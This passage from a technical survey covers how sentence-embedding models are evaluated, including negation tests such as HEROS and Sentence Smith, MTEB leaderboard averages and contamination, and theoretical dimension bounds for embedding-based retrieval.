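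STS pairs share some words, but seldom nearly all of them. On a measure of shared words from 0 to 100, STS-Benchmark pairs average 56. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) built a dataset whose pairs average 93. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments and made six altered versions of each, replacing one word with a synonym, an antonym, a typo or a random word, or negating the sentence in one of two places. For example, they changed "illegal" in "And that is why it is (or was) illegal" to "illegitimate", "legal" and "not illegal".

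HEROS does not specify correct similarity scores for its sentence pairs. Chiang and colleagues argue that a sentence and its negation differ for someone looking for paraphrases but may count as similar for someone searching for documents on a subject. They therefore compared only the average similarity of each kind of pair, after adjusting for the similarity each of 60 encoders assigns to random sentence pairs.

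The training data explained most of the differences:

- **Question–answer pairs:** Encoders trained only on these barely reacted to negation, probably because a negated answer still answers the question.
- **Paraphrase and NLI data:** Encoders trained on these reacted strongly to negation and to antonyms, with one very small model as an exception. NLI training uses contradictions as examples of sentences to push apart.
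- **A mixture of 32 datasets:** Encoders trained on all 1.17 billion pairs, of which only 0.24% came from NLI, mostly considered a negated sentence closer to the original than one with a synonym.

Some encoders less than 0.2 points apart on the STS benchmarks behaved very differently on HEROS. Small gaps are now normal among the top models. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), three large embedding models have Spearman correlations between 93.2 and 93.7 (times 100) on STS-Benchmark. Finding out whether any of them distinguishes "approved" from "not approved" requires a different test.

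### Sentence Smith

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, generate such tests automatically. The program works in four steps:

1. A parser turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning. For "The snake bites the tiger", a node for biting has one link to the snake as the biter and another to the tiger as the bitten.
2. A rule changes one element of the graph, for instance by exchanging the snake and the tiger.
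3. A generator turns the changed graph back into a sentence.
4. An NLI classifier compares the new sentence with the original, and the program keeps it only if the classifier is more than 90% confident that the two contradict each other.

The starting points are pairs of paraphrases, so each test item has three sentences, the original s, its paraphrase p and the edited sentence f. The encoder gets the item right if

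cos(s, p) > cos(s, f),

and vectors unrelated to the sentences would succeed half the time. The finished test has 13,193 items. Two people checked 200 of the edited sentences and judged that 98% to 100% had a different meaning from the original, although they found roughly 40% less fluent.

The table shows how often an edited sentence was at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was, across the 29 encoders that Li and colleagues tested.

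| Edit | Example of the change | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "near" a water hole becomes "far from" it | 30.96 |
| Negation | "you need to" becomes "you don't need to" | 29.17 |
| Swapped roles | people hit a hill; after the edit, water hits | 20.84 |
| Detail removed | "is not known" becomes "was known" | 10.33 |
| More general word | "sold" becomes "gave up" | 8.69 |

These failures depend on how much weight an encoder gives to the edit and how much it gives to shared words. Li and colleagues used two collections of paraphrases. In PAWS, the paraphrase keeps about 90% of the original's words, and most encoders got more than 90% of the items right. ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases in the other collection, where word overlap is only about 40%, so the edited sentence usually looks much more like the original than the paraphrase does. The best encoder, sentence-t5-large, fell from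 95.5% on PAWS to 82.0% on the ChatGPT paraphrases, and six of the 29 encoders fell below 50%. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* reports that no trained encoder did better than random vectors at placing paraphrases closer to the original than sentences with a changed meaning, and also attributes this to surface similarity.

An encoder that fails on negation may still represent "not" but give more weight to the vocabulary that the paraphrase replaced, so the failure does not prove that it ignores the word. Either way, the result is bad for someone who wants to find paraphrases.

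### Which edits are hardest

The ranking of the edits by failure rate is less certain than it looks. Li and colleagues attribute the low failure rate for more general words to a subtler change in meaning, but a subtler change should leave the edited sentence closer to the original and cause more failures. The filter is a likelier reason. Replacing "snake" with "animal" normally produces a sentence that the original entails, and the filter removes such sentences. Only the unusual cases that amount to a contradiction remain, and they make up between 5% and 8% of the items. The role swaps also contain accidental changes. In one, the generator turned the Swiss town of Klingau into "Klonau", which can also move the sentence's embedding away from the original.

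*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) changed both the filter and the comparison. It kept edits that are merely neutral towards the original and used a translation as the reference. For example, an encoder is given a sentence in Romansh and has to place the correct English version closer to it than the edited one. The benchmark covers more than 275 languages. With this design, negation was the easiest edit, and swapped roles, antonyms and more general words were about equally hard.

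Word overlap probably explains part of the reversal. A Romansh sentence shares few words with either English version, so the negated sentence no longer has an advantage over a reworded paraphrase. The looser filter would explain why more general words became harder. But the two studies also used different encoders, so neither explanation is certain.

The edits changed the embeddings of longer texts less. Accuracy was about 16% lower when the edited sentence was part of a paragraph than when it stood alone. An encoder has to fit the whole paragraph into one vector, and a single "not" is a small part of the paragraph.

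A high STS score did not guarantee a top result on ALEE. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which scores 93.4 on STS-Benchmark, got 80.1% of the items right on average and came sixth of 17 encoders. LaBSE, with roughly a tenth as many weights, got 87.9% right. It was trained to match translations and reject near misses, which is almost exactly what ALEE tests. But on Sentence Smith, which is entirely in English, LaBSE came 16th of 29.

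### When a negated sentence should stay close

Fact-checkers use embeddings to find out whether someone has already checked a claim. People often edit a claim when they repeat it, and the edited version should still lead to the same article. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) tests encoders on this task. GPT-4o rewrote claims from social media with typos, dialect, changed names or negation, and checked that the original fact-check still applied. For example, one article can address both "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu" and the negated version, "Covid-19 is not as deadly as the seasonal flu".

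The score is mean average precision over the first 20 results. For a claim with a single matching fact-check, it is 1 if the match comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and 0 if it is not among the 20. The table shows how many points the score changed after a single negation, on a dataset of short fact-checks and one of full articles. It also shows the share of Sentence Smith items with ChatGPT paraphrases that the same encoders got right, across all five edits.

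| Encoder | Sentence Smith (%) | Negated claims, short fact-checks | Negated claims, full articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 82.0 | −27.2 | −16.7 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 70.5 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| instructor-base | 66.1 | −3.7 | +2.8 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 55.7 | +3.5 | +2.7 |

Sentence-t5-large is the best of the 29 encoders in Sentence Smith and by far the worst of these four at finding fact-checks for negated claims. The likely reason, according to Magomere and colleagues, is that it was trained to push NLI contradictions apart, as Chiang and colleagues had also found. This raises its score in Sentence Smith, where a negated sentence must be farther away than a paraphrase, but lowers its score in claim matching, where a negated claim must still be matched to its article. BM25, a search method that only counts words, showed no drop in performance on negated claims.

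The results of the two tests can both hold, because in Sentence Smith the negated sentence competes with a paraphrase, while in claim matching the right fact-check competes with fact-checks on other subjects. An encoder that gave paraphrases a cosine of 0.9, negations 0.7 and unrelated claims 0.3 would do well on both. Sentence-t5-large seems to move negated sentences so far that fact-checks on other subjects end up closer. Further training on matched pairs of claims and fact-checks reduced its loss on full articles from 16.7 points to 7.2. On short fact-checks, a slower model that processes the claim together with each of the first 50 results recovered only part of the loss, leaving 18.5 points.

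Many programs act on a single similarity cut-off. A website that merges questions with a cosine above 0.6 would merge "Is this drug safe in pregnancy?" with "Is this drug not safe in pregnancy?" if the encoder scored the pair above that value. That may be welcome, since both questions need the same answer. But a system that used the same cut-off to decide whether two witnesses agree would make a serious mistake if it treated a statement and its negation as agreement. Whether an encoder should place a negated sentence near the original depends on the program that uses the embedding, so a negation score is informative only alongside the behaviour that the test counts as correct.

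### Training an encoder to notice negation

Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, tried to teach an existing encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, to separate sentences from their negations. For each of 50,000 sentences, they had GPT-3.5 write four versions with different kinds of negation, such as "is not flying" and "is grounded", and two hedged versions, such as "is reportedly flying". After they removed the versions that strayed too far from the original, 31,000 sentences remained. Combining each sentence's hedged versions with its negated ones gave 248,000 training examples.

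In each example the training pulls the hedged sentence p⁺ towards the original q and pushes negated sentences p⁻ away. The quantity it reduces is

loss = −log [ e^cos(q, p⁺) / (e^cos(q, p⁺) + Σ e^cos(q, p⁻)) ],

where the sum runs over the negated sentences. With a cosine of 0.8 for the hedged sentence and 0.9 for a single negated one, the loss is 0.74. If the training lowers the second cosine to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.51.

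In one of the paper's examples, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" before training, and only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". After training, the similarities were 0.39 and 0.85.

Truong and colleagues tested the original and retrained encoders on four negation benchmarks. One of them, NevIR, pairs two queries that differ in a negation with two documents, each of which answers one query. A model scores only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing gives 25%. A model that ignores the negation puts the same document first both times, so it always gets one query wrong. The original encoder scored 8.1%, although it had come eighth of 29 in Sentence Smith, and the retrained one scored 40.6%. The average over the four benchmarks rose from 32.1 to 54.2.

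To check for side effects, Truong and colleagues ran both versions on MTEB, a large benchmark suite for embedding models. The average score fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, which they describe as similar performance, but scores in individual categories changed much more.

| MTEB category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| Sentence pairs | 83.0 | 82.2 |
| Reordering search results | 68.8 | 66.9 |
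| Clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| Retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| STS | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Summarization | 27.5 | 31.0 |

Retrieval scores fell by about a sixth, and clustering scores fell by nearly as much. The published average is the plain mean of the seven categories, and it fell by only 1.7 points because gains in classification and summarization offset about 40% of the points lost in the other five. Much of the classification gain came from sentiment tasks, where people often express dislike through negation. The new encoder is the better choice for sorting reviews, but the old one is probably better for a search engine.

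Training on negated sentences seems to have caused most of the losses, although Truong and colleagues attribute them to forgetting, which is common when a model continues training on new data. In a second experiment, on a smaller set of MTEB tasks, training on hedged sentences alone left the retrieval score almost unchanged (48.5 before and 48.8 after), while training on negated sentences alone lowered it to 30.9 and training on both lowered it to 34.6. The drop after training on negated sentences fits the claim-matching results, because documents that deny a statement are often relevant to a search for it, but nobody tested the retrained encoder on claim matching.

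Negated sentences alone averaged 55.6 on negation, and negated and hedged sentences together averaged 54.2, which does not quite support Truong and colleagues' claim that the combination worked best. The hedged sentences did clearly protect some of the general performance. Adding more examples kept improving the negation scores and lowering the general ones, and Truong and colleagues put the best balance at around 150,000 examples.

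For comparison, they also asked Llama 3 8B, a language model, which of NevIR's two documents was more relevant to each query. It scored 74.0% without special training and 78.1% after training on the new data. Llama reads the query and the documents together, much as BERT does with a premise and a hypothesis, and does not have to reduce each document to one vector in advance. This makes it slower for search, because it has to read the documents again for every query, while a search engine can embed its documents once and reuse the vectors.

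## Broad embedding leaderboards and what their averages hide

When Truong and colleagues retrained an encoder, its retrieval score fell by a sixth, but its average score on MTEB barely changed. The loss was visible because MTEB covers many kinds of task, and that breadth is the best answer so far to the problems with single scores. But leaderboards usually rank models by their average, which can hide a loss like this one.

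### Eight kinds of task

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *MTEB* (2022). It has eight types of task, with up to 15 datasets each, and covers 112 languages.

| Type | Use of the embeddings | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Train a simple classifier on them | Accuracy |
| Clustering | Group texts by distance, without labels | V-measure |
| Pair classification | Decide from the distance whether two texts match | Average precision |
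| Reranking | Order a short list of candidates for a query | Mean average precision |
| Retrieval | Find the relevant documents in a collection | nDCG@10 |
| STS | Compare distances with human ratings | Spearman's ρ |
| Bitext mining | Find each sentence's translation | F1 |
| Summarization | Score summaries by their closeness to human-written ones | Spearman's ρ |

Most SentEval scores come from a trained classifier. In MTEB only the classification tasks train one, and the other seven types use the distances between vectors. V-measure is high when each group contains texts from one class and each class ends up in one group. The retrieval metric gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. With rel_i = 1 if the document at position i is relevant and 0 otherwise,

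DCG@10 = Σ_{i=1}^{10} rel_i / log₂(i + 1),

and nDCG@10 divides this by the highest value that any ordering could reach. If a query has one relevant document and the encoder places it third, the score is 1/log₂ 4, or 0.5.

Muennighoff and colleagues ran close to 5,000 experiments on more than 30 models and found that no model was best at every task. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* reports that, among the models it covers, ST5 leads on STS, MPNet leads on clustering and reranking, and LaBSE leads on matching translations but does poorly on retrieval.

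Accuracies, correlations and nDCG scores are not in the same units, so averaging them is a rough method. The MTEB software also computes a Borda rank, which gives a model m one point on each task for every model it beats:

B(m) = Σ_t (number of models that m beats on task t).

This removes the problem of units but ignores margins, so a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by 20.

Kenneth Enevoldsen and colleagues extended the benchmark to more than 500 tasks in *MMTEB* (2025). To reduce computation, they shrank the retrieval collections but kept the documents hardest to tell from the right answers. Embedding models with about seven billion weights led on English, but smaller models built on the multilingual encoder XLM-R Large beat them in highly multilingual settings and on languages with little training data.

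The maintainers also replaced the English benchmark. By then many models had trained on the original's datasets, so the second version uses tasks that developers train on less often. (It is separate from the software release of October 2025 that Hugging Face's *Introducing MTEB v2* (2025) describes.)

### Equal averages, different profiles

*The Embedder's Dilemma* compares ten language models with 26 embedding models on 37 MTEB tasks in five categories. The overall score is the mean of the five category means. Five of the 36 models show what this mean can hide:

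| Model | Classification | Clustering | STS | Pair classification | Retrieval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 85.2 | 66.6 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 64.5 | 77.6 |
| Octen-8B (embedding model) | 90.1 | 65.1 | 88.7 | 86.1 | 56.0 | 77.2 |
| SFR-2 (embedding model) | 90.8 | 66.7 | 77.9 | 85.3 | 48.8 | 73.9 |
| Jina-v5-Nano (embedding model) | 89.6 | 60.4 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 47.4 | 73.9 |
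| Qwen3.6-27B (language model) | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 62.4 | 73.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first overall because of its retrieval score. Over the other four categories it averages 80.9, while three embedding models average between 82.3 and 82.8, and ten embedding models beat it on classification. The retrieval test also suits a language model unusually well. Each collection holds at most 415 documents, and Gemini receives all of them in its prompt, which would not be possible for a search engine with millions of documents.

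Gemini's overall lead of 0.4 points over Octen-8B is not statistically significant. When the study redrew the set of tasks at random 10,000 times, the difference had a p-value of 0.85.

The last three models in the table all score 73.9 overall, but SFR-2 is nine points behind Jina-v5-Nano on STS, and Qwen3.6-27B is 13 points behind SFR-2 on clustering and about 14 ahead on retrieval. The tie also depends on weighting each category equally, which makes each of the four pair-classification tasks count two and a half times as much as each of the ten STS tasks. If all 37 tasks counted equally, Jina-v5-Nano would score 74.5, SFR-2 74.0 and Qwen3.6-27B 73.5.

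Category means hide differences too. The pair-classification category includes RTE3, a set of entailment problems from 2007. All 26 embedding models score between 84.8 and 85.7 on it, and 17 of them score exactly 84.8, including the two that come last overall, while the language models score between 88.8 and 96.7.

The likely reason is that MTEB sets the cut-off between "match" and "no match" using the test labels. A model whose distances are unrelated to entailment can still get the score for giving every pair the same label, which is probably 84.8. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it cannot capture the direction of entailment. So in this format, the task researchers once used to build general-purpose encoders barely separates today's embedding models, and a category mean of about 86 does not reveal this.

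The embedding models led on classification, but their classifier had the full labelled training set, while the language models had only instructions. For a bank customer's question, "How do I locate my card?", Gemini chose the label for lost or stolen cards. The dataset's answer is the label for cards that have not arrived yet, a convention that a classifier can learn from similar training questions.

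### Ranks within one domain

*FinMTEB* (2025) introduces a benchmark that covers seven of MTEB's task types using only financial text. The earlier *Do We Need Domain-Specific Embedding Models?* (2024) identifies the choice of datasets as the key difference from MTEB, so changes in rank should come mainly from the domain. A model's general rank does not reliably predict its rank on finance tasks, according to Bommarito's summary of the result in *SHELF* (2026).

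The retrieval scores in *The Embedder's Dilemma* show how large such reversals can be. The table gives the score for the top search result on three of the six retrieval tasks.

| Embedding model | All six retrieval tasks | Indian statutes | Financial questions | Public health questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-8B | 54.7 | 9.1 | 67 | 80 |
| F2LLM-14B | 52.1 | 12.2 | 67 | 85 |
| Qwen3-E-0.6B | 44.1 | 20.2 | 36 | 68 |

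The smallest of the three models has the lowest average but is clearly the best at matching the facts of a legal case to the relevant statutes. That task has only 50 queries, so the size of the model's lead is uncertain, but a law firm that relied on the average would probably choose the wrong model.

Bommarito's results are more favourable to rankings, which carried over to new text more reliably than scores did. He had language models write 62,899 documents to specified Library of Congress subjects and genres, then compared 25 set-ups, from word counting to recent encoders, on sorting and finding them. He repeated the subject tasks on passages from Project Gutenberg and on real catalogue records. His results are compatible with those of *FinMTEB* because he kept the task the same and changed the source of the text, while *FinMTEB* changes the subject matter of a whole benchmark.

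Bommarito also searched all 1,451 task definitions in the MTEB software and found none for library cataloguing. Even a benchmark this large contains only some of the columns in Potash's imaginary table of every possible task.

### Models trained on the benchmark's datasets

Many MTEB datasets come with a training part as well as a test part, and developers can train on the first without ever touching the second. A model trained this way learns the dataset's labelling habits, much as InferSent learned those of SNLI. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, the benchmark's maintainers, measure the overlap with a zero-shot score:

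z = 1 − n_train / n_total,

where n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark and n_train is the number the model trained on. The model e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a score of 95% on the second English version, so it trained on about one dataset in twenty. On the original English version, Chung and colleagues found that the highest-ranking models had trained on benchmark tasks, and that models with lower scores might generalise better.

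Training data can overlap with nearly half of a benchmark's tasks. The English training collection in *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 31 datasets and about two million examples. It includes data for 17 of the 37 tasks in *The Embedder's Dilemma*: five of the eight classification tasks, all nine clustering tasks and three of the ten STS tasks. A model trained on it would have a zero-shot score of 1 − 17/37, or 54%. The collection covers none of the six retrieval tasks, where embedding models trail. *The Embedder's Dilemma* acknowledges that part of their advantage on classification comes from such training.

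Zhang and colleagues also compared models trained on all their data with models trained on samples of it, some as small as 20%. The models trained on all the data did well on tasks like those in training, but on other MTEB tasks, specialised retrieval and code search, they could score below models trained on the 20% samples. Merging several models trained on different samples improved results on both kinds of task.

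Chung and colleagues report that the maintainers first responded to the problem by hiding every model unless its zero-shot score was 100% or its training data was unknown. Users objected that this favored developers who didn't disclose their training data over those who did. The maintainers dropped the filter and now show the information alongside the results. According to Futurum Group's *Does the New MTEB Leaderboard Set a New Standard*, users can see whether a model trained on benchmark data. The zero-shot score still depends on honest disclosure, and it counts datasets without measuring how much a model gained from each.

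The maintainers also stopped taking scores from developers' own model pages and now review submissions in a central repository. The old scores were hard to reproduce. Some models expect a prefix such as "query:" before a search query, and others need a different instruction for each type of task. The BGE models scored much lower until the software supported their prefixes.

In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, e5-mistral-7b-instruct ranks 35th of 36 models, with a correlation of 45.9 on the 2012 STS data. Yet Chung and colleagues describe the model as strong across the board, and it averages 85.9 on four English STS datasets in *HUME*, a study of human performance by El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025). The model may have been run without an instruction in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, which would explain the difference, though differences between the samples may also contribute.

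### RTEB and its private datasets

A test set that outside developers cannot train on would address contamination more directly. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) announced such a test for retrieval in October. The Retrieval Embedding Benchmark (RTEB) launched with 20 open datasets and 13 private ones, on subjects such as law, finance, health and code. The maintainers run the private tests themselves, publish statistics and sample items for each private dataset, and promise not to release models trained on the private data. The announcement treats a large drop in score from open to private data as a sign of overfitting and reports notable drops for some models.

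A drop on the private datasets can have other causes. Seven of the 13 are in German, French or Japanese, but only four of the 20 open datasets include a language other than English. A model that handles English best would therefore do worse on the private data even if it had never seen a benchmark. A reader commenting on the announcement noted that English-only models tended to do worse on the private datasets and multilingual ones better. A fair comparison uses either models with similar language coverage or only RTEB's English subset. If all such models lose ten points, the private data is harder, and only a model that loses much more than the others is suspect.

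Developers cannot train on a private dataset itself, but their models may already have trained on some of its text. One of the private finance datasets combines two public collections, Alpaca and FiQA, with some generated pairs, and FiQA is among the training datasets that Zhang and colleagues list. Hugging Face also acknowledges that about half of RTEB's datasets come from question-answering data, in which the question often shares words with the right passage. This overlap favours models that match keywords.

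MTEB no longer displays the private results. By February 2026, a code change had removed the column with the private average and based the ranking on the open datasets alone. In July 2026, MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page still described the removal as temporary. Until the column returns, users of the public ranking cannot make the comparison RTEB was built for.

### Predicting scores without labels

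Companies often have documents of their own but no labelled queries with which to test a model on them. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, investigated whether the vectors alone can predict which model will do well. They computed three scores from the way a model's vectors change from layer to layer, using only the input texts:

- **Displacement** is how far the main directions of the vectors turn between the input and the last layer.
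- **Neighbour retention** is how many of a text's nearest neighbours stay the same from one late layer to the next.
- **Alignment** is how closely the groups of similar texts at an earlier layer match those at the last layer.

For displacement, they take the r directions that account for 95% of the variation in the last layer and the same number from the input layer. If θ_1 to θ_r are the angles between these two sets of directions, the displacement is

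d = √(θ_1² + … + θ_r²).

All three scores correlated positively with MTEB results across 25 embedding models and 30 tasks, and displacement correlated most strongly. Jiang and colleagues also found positive correlations between the scores and results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, for six ordinary language models.

Embedding length may explain part of the displacement result. No angle can exceed π/2, so d cannot exceed (π/2)√r, which is about 11 for 50 directions and 22 for 200. Models with longer embeddings can spread their variation over more directions, which raises the limit on d, and they often score higher on MTEB too. Eger and colleagues showed how easily longer embeddings can be mistaken for better ones. Comparing only models with the same r would test whether that happens here.

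The scores were less useful for choosing which layers to remove from a model to make it faster. Neighbour retention, which had helped to predict MTEB results, did not help here. Measures from the same family as displacement worked only when very few layers were removed. When 15% or 20% of the layers were removed, only alignment beat random choice. So a score can correlate with quality across models without showing which parts of a model produce that quality.

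A single score per model, like the average it predicts, hides differences between tasks. A buyer could not have learned from it that SFR-2 is better than Qwen3.6-27B at clustering but much worse at retrieval.

### People on the same tasks

A score of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would get. El Assadi and colleagues had people complete samples of the tasks in 16 MTEB datasets, covering 26 dataset-language pairs, and scored 13 embedding models on the same items. People averaged 77.6 and came fourth, while the best model averaged 80.1. The table compares people with the best model for each kind of task.

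| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Arabic | 95.0 | 77.5 |
| Sentiment, Russian | 92.5 | 81.2 |
| STS, Arabic | 67.5 | 40.9 |
| Classification, English | 70.3 | 87.1 |
| Clustering, English | 67.4 | 85.1 |
| Reranking, English | 87.2 | 96.4 |

The 2.5-point gap is small because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. It also depends on the weighting, since 16 of the 26 combinations are in English. If each of the 14 pairings of task type and language counted once, people would come first with 78.2 and the best model would score 73.4.

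The human score is not a ceiling either. On a dataset of emotions in short texts, people scored 45.8, and two annotators agreed only moderately better than chance. When people grouped scientific papers from the arXiv repository by topic, their agreement was −0.001 on a scale where 0 is chance. Models scored higher than people on that task, but there was hardly any shared human judgement to compare them with. El Assadi and colleagues suggest that such "superhuman" results may come from models reproducing patterns in the labels, and they take low agreement as a sign that the task needs repair. People agreed much more on reranking, so the models' lead there is more meaningful.

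The human scores are rough estimates. Each person judged between 20 and 50 items per dataset. Two people did each English task and one did each of the others, and all were men aged 20 to 35 who worked in language technology. If the 95.0% on Arabic sentiment means 38 correct answers out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%. The best model's 77.5% is below that range, but many smaller gaps could be due to chance.

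### What the tasks measure

The arXiv result raises the question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is named for. Bommarito cites Bean and colleagues, who reviewed 445 benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses of this kind, and Raji and colleagues, who warn about benchmarks that are claimed to measure very broad abilities.

A high score on MTEB's arXiv clustering task means that a model's groups match the repository's own categories. A model can apparently score 84.8 on RTE3, an entailment test, without detecting entailment. The Banking77 question about locating a card tests both whether a classifier understands the customer and whether it has learned the dataset's conventions.

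The MTEB average is harder to justify because it stands for "embedding quality" in general. A sample of tasks can support a claim about all tasks if it is chosen to represent them, but contributors add datasets to MTEB largely because they exist and can be scored automatically. The average is good evidence about performance on those datasets, with the weights it gives them, and weaker evidence about a use that none of them resembles.

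A benchmark can be designed to make its scores easier to interpret. In natural collections, subject and style tend to go together, so a model can pass a test of subject by recognising style. Bommarito chose the subject, genre, audience and tone of many of his documents independently, producing combinations such as professional sermons about computer networks. The best method scored 0.89 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when it sorted documents into 21 subjects, but only 0.26 when it sorted them into 133 genres and forms. On pairs of documents that differed in tone or audience, the models did little better than chance. Counting words was competitive with trained encoders on classification. Bommarito says the benchmark still lacks reliable human annotation and that its scores do not estimate accuracy on a real library's catalogue.

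## A simple retrieval task that a single vector cannot solve

Benchmarks compare existing encoders, so a poor score doesn't rule out a better encoder. We can use mathematics to ask the more general question of whether any encoder with a fixed number of dimensions could serve every task. Potash approached this question through classification, and a group at Google DeepMind through search.

### Compressing a table of labels

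Potash imagines a table with a row for each sentence and a column for every possible label. The table has far more columns than an embedding has numbers, so a universal embedding of a sentence would have to compress that sentence's row.

Potash simulated this compression. For each SentEval dataset, he built a table with 70,000 rows and 120,000 columns, put the true labels in the first few columns, and filled the others with random zeros and ones. He then used singular value decomposition, which finds the strongest patterns in the data, to reduce each row to as few as 40 numbers, and trained the usual classifier on the result. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent.

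| Share of ones in the table | Numbers kept per sentence | Film reviews (MR) | Film sentiment (SST-2) | Question type (TREC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 99.88 | 100 | 98.0 |
| 1% | 40 | 99.98 | 100 | 90.4 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 61.62 | 99.89 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 40 | 50.63 | 97.47 | 18.6 |

Forty numbers are enough to keep the important labels when few labels apply to each sentence, but even 4,000 lose most of the information about question types when half of all labels apply. SST-2 does well throughout, probably because its sentences fill all 70,000 rows, which makes its labels one of the strongest patterns in the table. The question dataset fills only 8.6% of the rows. Compression therefore better preserves labels that apply to many sentences.

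The random columns make this a harsh test because they share no structure. Labels from real tasks should compress better because the tasks overlap. For example, a sentence labeled positive in one sentiment dataset would usually be labeled positive in another.

Potash also argues that compression must lose something, because no two rows or columns of the table are the same and the table therefore has full rank, so no column follows from the others. This is not quite right. If every sentence is either positive or negative and either subjective or objective, the positive and negative columns add up to the same thing as the subjective and objective columns, so any three of them determine the fourth. Loss is certain only if the table has more independent columns than the embedding has dimensions. That is very plausible for a table of all possible tasks, but nobody can count them.

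An imperfect copy of the table can also give the right answers. If the reconstructed values are 0.8 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", a classifier picks the right label even though both numbers are wrong. A better test of capacity is whether the right items score highest, and for search we can count the cases.

### A lower bound on the number of dimensions

For each query, an embedding-based search engine returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query's vector. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025), Weller, Boratko and colleagues asked how many dimensions the vectors need if every possible set of k documents is the right answer to some query.

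Let v_1 to v_n be the document vectors and u_S the vector of the query whose answer is the set S, all of length 1. The revised version of the paper requires every document in S to score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The number γ is the margin, and it protects the ranking against small errors, such as those from rounding the stored vectors. If all sets of k documents meet this condition, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

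d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof shows that the query vectors must keep a certain distance from each other, and then counts how many fit into the space:

1. Take two different sets of k documents, S and T. S contains a document i that is not in T, and T contains a document j that is not in S.
2. The query for S scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for T scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding the two inequalities gives (u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ.
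3. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so v_i − v_j has a length of at most 2. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so u_S and u_T are at least 2γ apart.
4. Draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector. The balls do not overlap, and they all lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin.
5. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. The small balls cannot take up more room than the large one, so C(n, k) · γ^d ≤ (1 + γ)^d. Dividing by γ^d and taking logarithms gives the bound.

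With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard in practice, 1 + 1/γ is 11, so each extra dimension allows at most 11 times as many queries. A million documents contain about 10^442 different sets of 100. This number is between 11^424 and 11^425, so an embedding needs at least 425 dimensions to retrieve every such set. For sets of 1,000 documents the minimum is 3,296, close to the 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings in research.

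However, no number of dimensions is enough to reach a margin of 0.1 with sets of 100. Suppose all document vectors are perpendicular, the ideal case for telling them apart. The best query for a set of k documents points in the direction of their sum. It scores 1/√k for each document in the set and 0 for the others, so for k = 100 the gap is 0.1 and the margin, which is half the gap, is 0.05. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that no arrangement does noticeably better when n is much larger than k. Wang and colleagues give the same limit in the revised version of a paper on the problem. So 425 is a correct lower bound, but for a condition that no set of vectors can meet. At the highest possible margin, 0.05, the formula gives 335.

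The formula also underestimates the dimensions needed near the highest margin. Bangachev and colleagues showed that the minimum number in this range grows in proportion to k log(n/k). For 100 out of a million documents, k log(n/k) is about 920, which must be multiplied by a constant that the proof does not determine. Going from a million documents to a billion raises the minimum by only about 75%, which helps to explain why embeddings of around 1,000 numbers work for very large collections.

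### Retrieval without a margin

If any positive gap will do, the size of the collection does not matter at all. Give each document its own number t and the vector (t, t², …, t^2k). To retrieve the documents with the numbers t_1 to t_k, use the polynomial

−(t − t_1)² · … · (t − t_k)²,

which is 0 for those documents and negative for all others. Its coefficients, leaving out the constant term, form the query vector. For k = 1 and documents at 1, 2 and 3, the query for the second document is −(t − 2)² = −t² + 4t − 4, so its vector is (4, −1). The documents (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) then score 3, 4 and 3. The same recipe retrieves any two documents out of a billion with four dimensions, or five if all vectors must have length 1.

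Mathematicians have known a construction of this size since 1985. The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper, from August 2025, had no margin condition, and the revised version acknowledges that without one the required dimension depends only on k. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that geometry does not limit search with embeddings and that the difficulty is learning good vectors.

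That conclusion does not account for numerical precision. With five-dimensional vectors and two documents to retrieve out of a million, Bangachev and colleagues guarantee a margin of about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ for such a construction, while ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits. Real systems also round or shorten their vectors to save space. The bound with a margin is therefore closer to practice, as long as vectors can reach that margin.

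### Optimising the vectors directly

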